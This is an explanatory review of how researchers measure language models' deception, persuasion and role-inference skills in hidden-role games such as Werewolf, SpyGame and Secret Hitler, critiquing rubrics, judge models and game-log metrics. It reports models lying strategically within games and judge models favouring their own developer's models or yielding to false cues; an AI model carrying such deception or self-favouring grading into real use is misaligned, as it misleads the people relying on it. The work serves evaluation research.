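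It is also possible that persuasion, role inference and deception reasoning are closely related in language models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should first state how they expect abilities to be related, then check whether the scores fit. Song and colleagues don't say which of their five abilities they expect to be closely related and which they expect to be distinct. Without such a prediction, a correlation of 0.92 is a reason to doubt that the scores measure the abilities they are named after, but it can't show that they don't.

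The relabelling test by Desai and colleagues is a fairly easy way to investigate further. It checks whether a benchmark's scores correlate more with tests of some other ability than with tests of its own. For example, BBQ is a social bias benchmark in which a model reads about two people and is asked which of them is strong when the text doesn't say. Its accuracy score correlates more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average, probably because a model can fail through prejudice or through careless reading. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so Song and colleagues could run some of the same models on WereAlign and check whether "persuasive statements" scores correlate more with reading comprehension than with persuasion. They would need to add a real measure of persuasion, such as how many listeners change their votes.

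### The advantage of writing the test

Gemini-2.5-Pro, which helped write the questions, leads on them by 10.6 points. On the two decision tasks, for which it wrote no options, it ranks second in vote alignment and fifth at identifying opponents.

Other research shows that models tend to do better on tests they have written. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Silencer*, 2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average of all seven, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a test written by people. The ratios were higher on the models' own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

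The first number is in different units from Gemini's lead of 0.106 on WereAlign, though the two look similar. WereAlign's 15 models average 51.1%, so advantages of the size Yuan and colleagues found would equal about 5 and 3 percentage points. That would be a large part of Gemini's lead, but not all of it.

In their experiments, the advantage came mainly from wrong answer keys, which accounted for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that marks a wrong answer as correct will often make the same mistake when it takes the test, and get credit for it. This should affect WereAlign less if its correct answers come from what the players did, but it is unclear how much Gemini contributed to writing them. The appendix mentions a "self-consistency check" to ensure that each question has a single best option. If Gemini did this check and the researchers dropped questions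 on which it disagreed with the key, they would have removed some of the questions it was likely to get wrong.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, mainly on translation from languages such as Bemba and Aymara. When each model wrote the texts and graded the translations, it ranked itself first. Gemini ranked itself about 0.26 places higher than the other two models ranked it. When Gemini only wrote the texts and a separate program graded the translations, this advantage fell to about 0.12. WereAlign is closer to the second case, since scoring only involves comparing letters. When the models had to supply a reference translation with each text, they also wrote texts that were easier for them to translate. Something similar could happen when Gemini writes a question and its answer together.

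Gemini-2.5-Pro may have scored highest because it was the best of these models at following a long and confusing conversation, not because it wrote the options. Its second place on votes supports this, because having written the options didn't help it there. It also leads in all five categories, and would still be in first place if we subtracted 3 to 5 points for an unfair advantage.

One way to compare the explanations is to predict the question scores from the decision scores. A straight line fitted to the other 14 models predicts about 59% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 13 points below its actual score. No other model scores as far above the line, but DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in writing the test, is 10 points above it and GPT-5-nano is 12 points below. Gemini-2.5-Pro's result is therefore suggestive, but could easily be due to chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which might share some of Gemini-2.5-Pro's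 tendencies, ranks sixth on the questions, eighth at identifying opponents and 12th on votes. This fits an advantage for the whole Gemini family, but it is also weak evidence.

Yuan and colleagues reduce the advantage by having several models write questions, rephrase one another's questions and help correct the answers. With all these measures in place, the average correlation between the generated tests and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Song and colleagues could run a smaller experiment on WereAlign by keeping the questions and human answers, having GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 write new wrong options, and measuring how much of Gemini's 10.6-point lead remains.

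## Can people or judge models rate social skill from a transcript?

To find out how well a model argues or lies in its own words, a person or a judge model has to grade what it said against a rubric. Raters often agree closely, but they may be grading something other than the intended ability.

### How a rubric rating is made

A rubric specifies what raters grade, which scale they use, what they see, and how to combine their grades. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides a rubric for conversations in general, which many later studies have reused. Two characters, played by models or people, act out a scene of up to 20 turns. In one scene, a buyer wants to pay $80 for an antique chair, the seller wants $90, and neither knows the other's goal. After the scene, raters grade each character on seven dimensions, together called SOTOPIA-EVAL.

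| Dimension | Scale | What the rater judges | Correlation of GPT-4's grades with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.71 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned new and important information | 0.33 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether its relationships and reputation got better or worse | 0.56 |
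| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Whether it gained or lost economically | 0.62 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept its secrets | 0.22 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws | 0.33 |

The last column covers characters played by models. The scales for secrets and social rules have a maximum of 0 because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and good behaviour as expected and give no credit for them.

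Several people graded each character, and the human score is the average of their grades. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) explains that the overall score is the plain average of the seven dimensions. The dimensions are weighted equally, but some contribute more than others to the differences between models. In the original results, GPT-4 averages 3.31 overall and the weakest model, MPT-30b-chat, averages 1.87. Goal completion and believability account for about two-thirds of that gap. Secrets and social rules account for almost none of it, because all four models scored between −0.14 and −0.07 on both. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence of discretion, which matters a lot in Werewolf.

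AIWolfDial, an annual competition for Werewolf-playing agents, uses a rubric made for the game. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, describe the 2026 rules. Besides win rate, human judges and a language model assess each agent on six criteria:

- natural wording
- natural replies in the context of the conversation
- consistency in what the agent says
- a match between its words and its actions in the game
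- a rich and consistent portrayal of its assigned character
- teamwork with its own side, in nine-player games only

The two criteria about consistency and actions permit lies and contradictions that make strategic sense for the agent's role. Without this exception, a werewolf would lose points for playing well. But to apply it, a judge has to know the agent's role and guess its intentions. In the invented game from the first section, Ben's false claim to be the seer is clearly permitted. His earlier praise of Cleo, whom he then accuses, could be a mistake or an attempt to look friendly, and careful judges might disagree about which.

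Most of these criteria concern the quality of the dialogue. None measures whether the agent persuaded or deceived anyone, so a high grade can't show that it has either skill.

### Do judge models grade as people do?

The correlations in the table are from 2023, when GPT-4 was the only model that gave usable grades. It did best on goal completion, where a transcript often contains a clear answer, such as the price of the chair. Its correlations on secrets and social rules are low partly because nearly every character scores close to 0, so even small disagreements weaken the correlation. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.503 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

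Two studies from October 2026 give very different impressions of newer judge models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models handled complaints from simulated customers. Raters graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process, and how fair the outcome was. GPT-5 agreed with the three human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Its grades correlated with theirs at 0.79 to 0.83, while the human raters' grades correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.83 on average, depending on the dimension.

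In contrast, *SocialArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that judge models were poor at comparing replies in social situations. In one situation, a successful founder has coffee with a former colleague whose career has stalled, and two anonymous models each write what the founder says next. Raters choose the better reply or mark both as good or both as poor. On 152 comparisons, a human annotator matched the experts' choice 84% of the time. Four judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched it 43% to 45% of the time.

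The tasks differ, which probably explains much of this. The complaint conversations range from bad to good, and a correlation can be high even if a judge is consistently too generous. SocialArena requires an exact match with the experts' verdict, so a judge that prefers the first reply is wrong if the experts called both good. The human annotators faced the same rule and did far better, although their training may have taught them when to call a tie. So a judge that can tell good players from bad ones may still be unreliable at comparing two strong ones.

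### What distorts a rating

Raters often let a general impression affect every grade they give, which psychologists call the halo effect. A villager who speaks elegantly might get high marks for logic, persuasion and teamwork, even if their argument was poor. High correlations between the grades don't prove a halo effect, because some players really are good at all the skills being graded.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in ratings of student essays as how strongly a rater's sub-scores still correlate after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the rater's strictness. On one set of essays, the median for judge models was 0.19, while two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the judges' median was 0.37, and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for the models and the people, found the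 opposite, so Sunkavalli considers the question open. At least on essays, there is no good evidence that judge models show a stronger halo effect than people.

Tanaka and colleagues had ten people watch 60 games of Werewolf and rate the dialogue on six statements, for instance about coherence and the timing of remarks. Their new agent got a higher average than a simpler one on all six, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The six results aren't necessarily separate pieces of evidence, because a slightly better general impression could have raised all the averages through the halo effect. When asked directly, four people preferred the simpler agent, three preferred the new one and three had no preference. Only one person rated each game, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement between raters.

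Knowing who won can also change a rating. Ben's claim to be the seer looks skilful to a rater who knows it worked, but careless to one who has just noticed the contradiction. In the study by Tanaka and colleagues, the raters saw the votes and eliminations as they watched. When He and colleagues applied SOTOPIA-EVAL to SocialGym, the transcripts given to the judge model also included how each game ended.

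Related experiments suggest that such information easily influences judge models. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge model checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but a false cue it had seen beforehand from a supposed expert lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70, and it failed the agent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seeing earlier scores for the same work affected a judge's own scores, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the case tested. Neither experiment involved the winner of a game, so they don't show how large the effect would be in Werewolf.

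The effect of length is less predictable. In the medical conversations that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines, longer answers generally got better ratings. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that extra length was particularly likely to sway a judge model that answered without reasoning first, and that reasoning made it more robust.

Ng and colleagues found the reverse. After they accounted for the agent and the scenario, doubling an agent's word count was associated with a drop of about 0.38 points (assuming they used natural logarithms) in the grade for how it treated the customer. This doesn't necessarily mean that the judge disliked long replies, because an agent that handles a complaint badly often needs more turns to settle it and so uses more words.

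When speech is fluent, ratings of how naturally a character behaves can also fail to distinguish people from a model. On SOTOPIA's hardest scenes, GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8. Yet GPT-4 as judge gave its own characters 9.25 for believability and characters played by people about 9.1, and human raters showed similar trends.

Judge models also tend to favour models from the same developer. This bias is hard to measure because those models' answers may simply be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. Ng and colleagues therefore put all the grades on a common scale and compared each judge's grade with the average of three other judges' grades for the same conversation. By this measure, each of the four judges graded an agent from its own developer most generously. The advantage ranged from 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5 to 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

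"Family" may be too broad a word, because GPT-5 didn't clearly favour GPT-4o and marked GPT-4o mini down. The advantage was too small to change the ranking much, since all four judges put the top four agents in the same order. It could matter more between closely matched models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found the same tendency in eight models, each tested on conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. All 32 estimates were positive, and the effect didn't consistently grow or shrink as conversations got longer.

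### What three raters agreed on in Werewolf

*Tells of a Lying Machine*, from November 2026, is the most detailed comparison of ways to measure how werewolves talk. It analyses 5,404 public speeches from 150 Chinese-language games between 12 models. Each game has 12 players: three ordinary werewolves, a wolf king who can shoot someone when he dies, four ordinary villagers, and a seer, witch, hunter and guard.

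Comparing everything the werewolves say with everything the village says would mix the effect of being a werewolf with the effect of having a particular role to talk about. For example, a seer talks about night checks because that is the seer's job, and an ordinary villager has none to report. The paper calls this a role-topic confound.

A simple text classifier trained to tell the two sides apart was right 85.7% of the time. This is not clear evidence that it detected lies, because a similar classifier could tell the village's special roles from its ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although they are all on the same side. Both figures are probably too high, because speeches from one game could appear in both the training and the test data.

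The main analysis therefore compares 1,394 speeches by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. This removes much of the confound but not all, because werewolves still know who their teammates are, have a different goal, and sometimes pretend to have a special role.

The researchers first counted words from 12 lists, adjusting for the speaker's model and the length of the speech. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and also more expressing uncertainty. The two groups differed most clearly on a list for emotional intensity, where werewolves scored 0.139 higher per 100 words or word fragments. Almost all of this difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the difference fell to 0.002, while removing any one of the other 12 words left it between 0.134 and 0.146.

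*Tai* often has little to do with emotion. One werewolf used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence. Another used it in a phrase meaning that something "does not really support" an explanation. The werewolves may simply have commented on other players' claims more often.

Three Chinese speakers who knew the game then rated speeches from 0 to 3 on six dimensions, without being told who was speaking or which side the speaker was on. The sample had 432 speeches, or 392 after leaving out the wolf kings. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

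| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Alpha | Werewolves' score minus villagers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional overload | Intense emotion dominates the speech | 0.958 | +0.19 |
| Hollow appeals | The main argument is only trust or loyalty | 0.948 | +0.08 (unclear) |
| Certainty projection | Absolute confidence despite uncertainty | 0.867 | −0.05 (unclear) |
| Overcompensation | Exaggerated self-defence | 0.902 | +0.42 |
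| Trust performance | The speech centres on being trustworthy | 0.867 | +0.32 |
| Self-reference | The speaker's own identity or position dominates | 0.893 | +0.26 |

The agreement is excellent, and four of the differences are clear. But the dimensions aren't validated measures of deception, and nobody checked whether the speeches were true. The researchers kept the four dimensions with clear differences partly because they had already separated the two sides in an earlier screening by two language models.

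Overcompensation shows how raters can agree without measuring deception. Suppose the other players accuse an innocent villager, and he spends his whole speech defending himself. All three raters might correctly give the speech a 3 for its long defence, even though he was telling the truth. The raters saw each speech on its own, so they couldn't check whether the accusations against a speaker justified such a long defence.

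Werewolves showed more emotion by both the word count and the human ratings, but the two measures correlated at only 0.157 across the 392 speeches. They mostly picked out different speeches, so their agreement about the groups doesn't show that they measure the same thing. For certainty, the two methods gave different results even at the group level. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty, but the raters, who also considered whether a claim had any basis, found no clear difference.

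Five judge models next guessed a speaker's side from a single speech. Each judge first saw four speeches by the same model from other games, two as a werewolf and two as a villager. Half of the 480 test speeches came from werewolves, so random guessing would give 50%. The judges scored between 60.8% and 70.2%. The lowest-scoring judge, GPT-oss, recognised about 80% of the villagers but only 41% of the werewolves, so it tended to label speakers as villagers.

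These results show that a speech contains some clues to the speaker's side. They don't show that the judges detected lies, and the study didn't identify which clues the judges used. The accuracy also doesn't directly measure how well the werewolves deceived anyone, because the other players in a real game can use the whole conversation and the votes, and they may notice different things.

In a final experiment, six models wrote speeches for 200 moments from these games. The public conversation stayed the same, but the prompt changed the speaker's identity and goal. Models prompted as werewolves who should speak like villagers used more words expressing certainty. They also scored higher on the emotion list, but this difference disappeared without *tai*, just as it had in the real games.

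### Which precautions help

Hiding who produced a speech is easy and removes one source of bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own work or another model's can bias the grade in either direction. A model's writing style remains after its name is removed, so a judge might still favour models from its own family.

Hiding players' roles from raters is harder in Werewolf, because a rater needs to know the speaker's role to tell whether a lie was strategic. An organiser could use two groups of raters, one that grades how convincing a speech is without knowing the roles, and another that knows the roles and grades whether the lies made sense.

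The result of the game should also be hidden where possible. Ending the transcript before the vote is safer than telling the judge to ignore the result, since a warning didn't help in the anchoring experiment. Raters can then still see the accusations a speaker was answering, which the raters in *Tells of a Lying Machine* couldn't.

A scale is easier to use consistently when it describes observable behaviour at each level. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) compared judge models' grades with experts' ratings of counselling. Grades for whether the conversation completed the expected phases correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.33 to 0.44 in all three collections. Grades on an empathy item copied from a rating scale correlated at only −0.05 to 0.23. In exam grading, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026)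 found no length bias or family bias when judges had a detailed rubric. Without the rubric, judges gave higher scores and agreed less with one another. These results may not apply to Werewolf speeches, which, unlike exams, have no official answers.

To reduce the halo effect, a judge model can grade each dimension in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its standard method, and Sunkavalli found that it roughly halved the effect on essays, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. It takes more compute because the judge has to read the same transcript several times.

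Using several judges from different developers helps offset family preference, since each judge favours different players. But their grades need adjusting before being combined. Sunkavalli's strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human grades. One update to a judge model lowered its average grade by 133 points. If a benchmark changes judges partway through, such a shift could look like a change in the players. Asking the same judge repeatedly makes its grade more stable but doesn't correct its bias.

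Even a large panel of judges can share a mistake. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), two judge models from different families classified a counsellor's replies, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.61. One of them had an agreement of only 0.29 with the consensus of three trained people. The people also disagreed a good deal with each other, so the judge's errors only partly explain the low figure, but the agreement between the two models would still have been a misleading measure of their accuracy.

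For this reason, *Stable Personas* (2026) compared three judge models' ratings of ADHD signs in simulated people with human experts' ratings on 20 texts, rather than relying on the high agreement among the models. The models' ratings showed excellent agreement with the experts'. Experts would be a useful check in Werewolf too, although their ratings can't show whether a speech changed any votes.

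## What can be counted directly from the game log?

A program can compute event metrics from the game log without a rater or an answer key, because the deal determines who the werewolves are. The log contains votes, accusations, night actions and deaths. Many researchers also have the players report privately whom they suspect. These metrics are meant to measure three abilities: inferring hidden roles or other secrets, concealing one's own role, and changing other players' votes.

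### Winning and surviving in SpyGame

Kim, Seo and Kim made an early case for event metrics with SpyGame, their variant of Spyfall. Six citizens know a secret location, such as a school, and one spy doesn't. Each turn, a player either asks another player about the location or accuses someone. After an accusation, the other five players vote, and the game ends if they all agree. From the second turn on, the spy also secretly guesses the location and rates its certainty out of 10. If the rating reaches 9, the program announces the guess and the game ends. If the game continues past turn nine, everyone votes for a suspect. The spy wins if the announced location is right or a citizen is voted out, and the citizens win if the final vote is tied.

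Kim and colleagues tested models only as the spy, because a citizen's results depend on five teammates. GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B each played 21 games against strong citizens (GPT-4) and 21 against weak ones (Llama 2), for a total of 168 games. These models are now outdated, but their results still show why two common outcome measures can give conflicting results.

Against strong citizens, GPT-4 had the best win rate, 80.95%, or 17 games of 21. Llama 2 survived longest, with an average of 9.00 turns to GPT-4's 5.80. The published percentages are enough to work out how each game ended:

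| Spy | Won by correct guess | Won because a citizen was voted out | Lost by wrong guess | Lost because caught | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5.80 |
| Gemini | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6.95 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 9.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 3.71 |

Llama 2 survived to the last turn in every game because it never announced a guess. It won about half of those games, when the citizens voted for a fellow citizen. GPT-3.5 had the shortest games because it usually guessed early and wrongly. A spy that correctly guesses the location on turn three gets a worse survival score than one that never works it out, so survival is close to useless as a measure of skill here. Survival has a similar flaw in Werewolf, where the werewolves may spare a player like Finn because he is harmless.

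### The seven SpyGame metrics

Kim and colleagues replaced these two outcome measures with seven metrics. The first four are meant to measure "subtext inference" (here, working out the location), and the last three "deceptive control" (blending in). The scores are for games against strong citizens, except for information catching, which they measured only against weak ones.

| Metric | Formula | GPT-4 | Gemini | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
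|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess success | correct announced guesses / announced guesses | 81% | 50% | 28% | none made |
| Notice rate | games in which the spy identified the location / all games | 62% | 33% | 29% | 10% |
| Information catching | games with a correct guess / games, counting only those in which a citizen named the location | 88% | 61% | 93% | 20% |
| Information deduction | the same, counting only games in which no citizen named it | 62% | 30% | 29% | 0% |
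| Caught rate | games in which the citizens caught the spy / games the spy lost | 25% | 22% | 7% | 100% |
| Vote rate | citizens' votes for the spy / all citizens' votes | 33% | 36% | 25% | 45% |
| Vote entropy | average over games of −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of citizens' votes for player j | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Models with similar win rates can differ on the inference metrics. Against strong citizens, Gemini won 12 games and Llama 2 won 11, but Gemini found the location in seven games and Llama 2 in two. GPT-3.5 nearly always used a location that a weak citizen had given away, but rarely worked one out from hints. Against weak citizens, GPT-4 and Gemini both won 19 of 21 games. GPT-4 won all 19 by guessing the location, while Gemini won seven because the citizens voted out the wrong player.

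Even these metrics partly measure something other than the intended ability. Llama 2 scored 20% for information catching mostly because it didn't report enough certainty to trigger an announcement, rather than because it missed what citizens gave away. It identified the location in 15 of its 21 games against weak citizens but announced a guess in only five.

The concealment metrics are weaker. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was the best of the four at deceptive control, largely because of its 7% caught rate. That rate is the share of its lost games in which it was caught, but GPT-3.5 lost 13 of its 14 by guessing wrongly before the citizens had a chance to catch it. As a share of games that didn't end with a guess, the caught rates are 20% for GPT-4, 29% for Gemini, 33% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 drops from first to third, although its new figure is one game out of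 three. Its vote rate is also based on only three votes out of 12, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 53% even if we treat the votes as independent.

Vote entropy is high when the citizens scatter their votes. Kim and colleagues regard a low vote rate with high entropy as the ideal for a spy, but under the rules of the final vote, a spy is better off when the citizens unite against one innocent player. If five citizens vote for the sixth, who votes for someone else, the entropy is 0.65 bits and the spy wins. If the six votes split evenly among three citizens, the entropy rises to 1.58 bits, but the spy wins only if its own secret vote breaks the tie.

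### Four kinds of reasoning failure

To find out why the models failed, Kim and colleagues also carried out a thematic analysis, in which people read the logs, name recurring patterns and then label every case. Three annotators developed the labels from 15 games without knowing which model was playing, and revised them over five rounds. They found four patterns:

- **Exposure:** a citizen names the secret location in public. In one game set on an airplane, a citizen asked about the maximum speed of an airplane in an emergency. This happened in 125 of 729 citizen utterances.
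- **Dissociation:** the spy treats its own earlier remarks as another player's and uses them as evidence. This affected 59 of the 506 pieces of spy reasoning.
- **Memory distortion:** the spy relies on something that never happened, such as a conversation between two players who hadn't spoken to each other (32 of 506).
- **Character ambiguity:** the spy forgets which side it is on or adopts the citizens' goal, for example by planning a question that will help "identify the spy" (21 of 506).

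The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 for exposure and between 0.49 and 0.65 for the other labels. Unlike the seven metrics, these labels are human judgements, but they show problems that vote counts would not. For example, a spy that mistakes its own words for a clue is losing track of who is speaking more than it is misreading subtext.

The link between the failures and the metrics is less convincing. Kim and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 had the most dissociation and memory distortion against strong citizens, and the worst inference, but in their tables Llama 2 has slightly more memory distortion and lower inference scores. Character ambiguity ranks the four models in the same order as the caught rate, but not if the caught rate is calculated without dividing by games lost.

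### Inferring roles

A direct way to measure role inference is to ask the players. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of six strategy games, defines identification precision in Werewolf as the number of correct role identifications divided by the number of attempts. An agent can therefore raise its score by naming a role only when it is sure.

By contrast, Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, a master's thesis on the game Secret Hitler, asks the tested model for everyone's role after each round and counts "unknown" as wrong, so this metric penalises caution. In the five-player version, three liberals face one fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, the players elect a government, which secretly chooses between liberal and fascist policies. The fascist side can win by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three fascist policies have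 passed.

Five models each played as a liberal alongside four simple programs. The two reasoning models did best, with R1 Distill 70B identifying 44.3% of roles correctly and Qwen 3 32B 41.4%. Bauer compares this with 37.5% for random guesses that match the mix of roles. But two of the other four players are liberals, so a model that called everyone a liberal would score 50% without identifying the fascist or Hitler. The breakdown by role is more informative. R1 Distill recognised the fascist 61% of the time, Hitler 36% and fellow liberals 40%.

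*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, the July 2026 Werewolf study, takes its running estimates of players' roles from a rule-based program, not from the agents' own statements. The top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time, but that figure includes the estimates kept for werewolves, who know their teammates. When only the village received the estimates, the rate was 49.3%, compared with 37.5% for picking one of the eight other players at random. The estimates gave werewolves only about 4 percentage points more suspicion than everyone else.

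The study's adherence metric, the share of actions aimed at the top suspect, also mixes the two sides, so the 21% reported earlier is weak evidence that agents ignored good advice. Adherence was 37% when only the village had the estimates and 9% when only the werewolves had them. A werewolf whose top suspect is a teammate usually has good reason to aim elsewhere. With a prompt that pressed agents harder to follow the estimates, adherence rose only from 25% to 28%, and the village didn't win more often.

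Votes are a poorer guide to belief than private answers because players sometimes vote deceptively, which is why Song and colleagues score the two separately. In SocialGym, He and colleagues count only village votes, which removes most of the deliberate deception. But their rule treats a vote for a dead player as a miss, so a model can score below chance by losing track of who is alive. This may partly explain why only 16% of Qwen3-1.7B's votes hit a werewolf. In Insider, a different hidden-role game, the same model found the hidden opponent with 75% of its votes. Chance levels differ between the games, but it is hard to see both figures as measurements of one general ability to spot liars.

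### Concealing a role

Bauer's deception retention rate measures how well a fascist or Hitler stays hidden. Each guess about the player's role gets a score:

- 1 if the guess is "liberal" or "unknown"
- 0.5 if it confuses the fascist with Hitler
- 0 if it is exactly right

The rate is the average of these scores. "Unknown", which counts as a failure of inference when a liberal gives it, now counts as a successful deception. Nobody knows anything in the first round, so every player starts with a high rate, which falls as evidence accumulates.

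The definition refers to guesses by the other players, but for the reported results Bauer had Llama 3.3 70B read the messages and actions and guess instead. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) also uses a detector model, which reads a game of Mafia and guesses who the two mafia members are. The paper reports how often the detector finds at least one of them and how often it finds both, and compares games between language models with games between people. Such metrics are halfway between an event metric and a judge model's rating, because the detector's guess is a judgement but the dealt roles determine whether it is correct. They also depend on the detector's skill, since a weak detector would make every player look good at lying.

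In Bauer's games, the reasoning models won more often than the others but were worse at hiding their roles. R1 Distill won 97% of its games as Hitler. Bauer attributes the poor concealment partly to private reasoning that leaked into the public chat, sometimes because the model ran out of space before it had finished thinking. The detector could read these leaks, but the four opponents were programs that judged players by actions such as the policies they enacted, so a leaked confession probably did little to hurt the model's chances of winning. The concealment metric therefore reflected a serious fault that the win rate did not show and that human opponents would have exploited at once.

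Survival is sometimes a measure of concealment too. Tang and colleagues count how often key roles, such as the seer, survive to the end of a Werewolf game. A seer can raise this figure by never telling anyone what she has learned, but that makes her much less useful to the village. In the invented game, Gita's death on the first night would lower the village's score even though she made no mistake.

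### Moving other players' votes

*Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024) uses the role of sheriff to study opinion leadership in Werewolf. The players elect a sheriff on the first day, who decides who speaks first and sums up the discussion before the vote. Each player privately guesses everyone's role and gives a confidence from 5 to 10, which the researchers convert into a trust score. A villager with a confidence of 9 has a trust score of 9 if she thinks the sheriff is innocent, and 11 − 9 = 2 if she thinks the sheriff is a werewolf.

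Two metrics measure the sheriff's opinion leadership. Ratio compares the players' trust in the sheriff with their trust in everyone else. Decision Change is the share of players who switch their vote to match the sheriff's. Du and Zhang concluded that few of the models they tested could act as opinion leaders.

Both numbers are useful because players can trust a sheriff without changing their minds. Decision Change also comes closer to measuring persuasion than a rating of the speech does, and it resembles Zhang and colleagues' comparison of votes before and after a message. But part of the effect comes from being sheriff, because the moderator tells everyone that the sheriff will advise them on how to vote, and the players have just chosen this person for the role. A model that leads well as sheriff may have less influence as an ordinary villager.

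The voting success score in DSGBench mixes influence with inference. It measures how often a player's votes at critical moments succeed, for example by eliminating an opponent or saving an ally. In the invented game, the model's vote for Ben was accurate but counts as a failure because the others eliminated Cleo. A villager who silently joined a correct majority would get full credit.

### Choosing which events count as skill

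Tang and colleagues classify voting success and key-role survival as team collaboration, and identification precision as social reasoning. Another designer could reasonably classify voting success as a test of lie detection. The researchers used "expert insights" into each game to choose the metrics, then rescaled them and combined them with weights, adding measures from the negotiation game Diplomacy to both categories. GPT-4o scored highest of six models in both categories, with 83.3 on social reasoning and 34.3 on team collaboration. The gap between its two scores mostly reflects what the researchers counted and how they scaled it. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on both because of formatting failures, since it couldn't produce valid actions, rather than poor social skill.

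One of these metrics, the game state impact rate, is meant to value every action a player takes. It relies on Bauer's evaluation function, which scores each position in Secret Hitler from −1 (a decisive fascist advantage) to 1 (a decisive liberal advantage), much as a chess program evaluates a board. The score combines the policies passed, the cards left in the deck, the president's powers, how well the liberals have identified roles, and the risk that Hitler will be elected. A player's impact rate is the average change in this score after their actions. The sign is reversed for fasc­ists, so a positive rate always means a change in favor of the player's own side.

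For Hitler, average impact on this metric was negative even though the models usually won. Llama 3.3 70B had an average impact of −0.052 in that role and won 84.6% of its games, while Gemma 3 12B had −0.058 and won 79.5%. According to Bauer, they won because Hitler's best strategy is to act like the most agreeable liberal at the table until the others elect him. Passing a liberal policy helps the liberals on the board but also earns their trust. The function apparently gives too much weight to the effect on the board, so it scores good deception as a mistake.

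Some events are easier to classify as mistakes. In the July 2026 Werewolf study, the witch can poison one player, and poisoning a villager directly helps the werewolves. Without the running estimates, witches used the poison in 29 of 200 games and killed someone on their own side 22 times. With the estimates, they used it in 11 games and killed someone on their own side four times. A witch has hardly any strategic reason to poison an ally, so this is a reasonable count of bad decisions. However, it applies only to games with a witch, and poisonings are rare, so the error rates are imprecise. The rate was 76% without the estimates (95% interval 58% to 88%) and 36% with them (15% to 65%).

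## Do component scores and game results move together?

If models win hidden-role games through deduction, persuasion and deception, those with higher scores for these abilities should win more often. Some agreement between ability scores and game results would therefore make the scores more believable, but perfect agreement would make them redundant, because game results are much easier to record. The best evidence comes from studies that measured both in the same games, or that changed one ability and measured the effect on results.

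### A judge that knew who had won

He and colleagues had a judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, grade every player in all 4,588 games of the SocialGym tournament on the seven SOTOPIA-EVAL dimensions. In 92.5% of the 15,501 pairs of players who finished the same competitive game with different scores, the player who did better in the game also had the higher average grade, counting tied grades as half.

One of the seven dimensions is goal completion, and a player's goal in a game is usually to win, so some agreement between grades and game results was inevitable. Agreement fell to 81.0% when goal completion was excluded. Across the ten models, the correlation between average grade and Elo rating was 0.98 with goal completion and 0.95 without it.

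These correlations are so high partly because averaging over more than a thousand games per model removes most of the luck, and partly because the pool includes models that are weak at nearly everything. The judge's believability grade alone ranks the models almost as well, with a correlation of about 0.94.

None of these figures can show that good play wins games, because the judge could see who had won. A judge that gave players higher grades because they had won would produce the same pattern.

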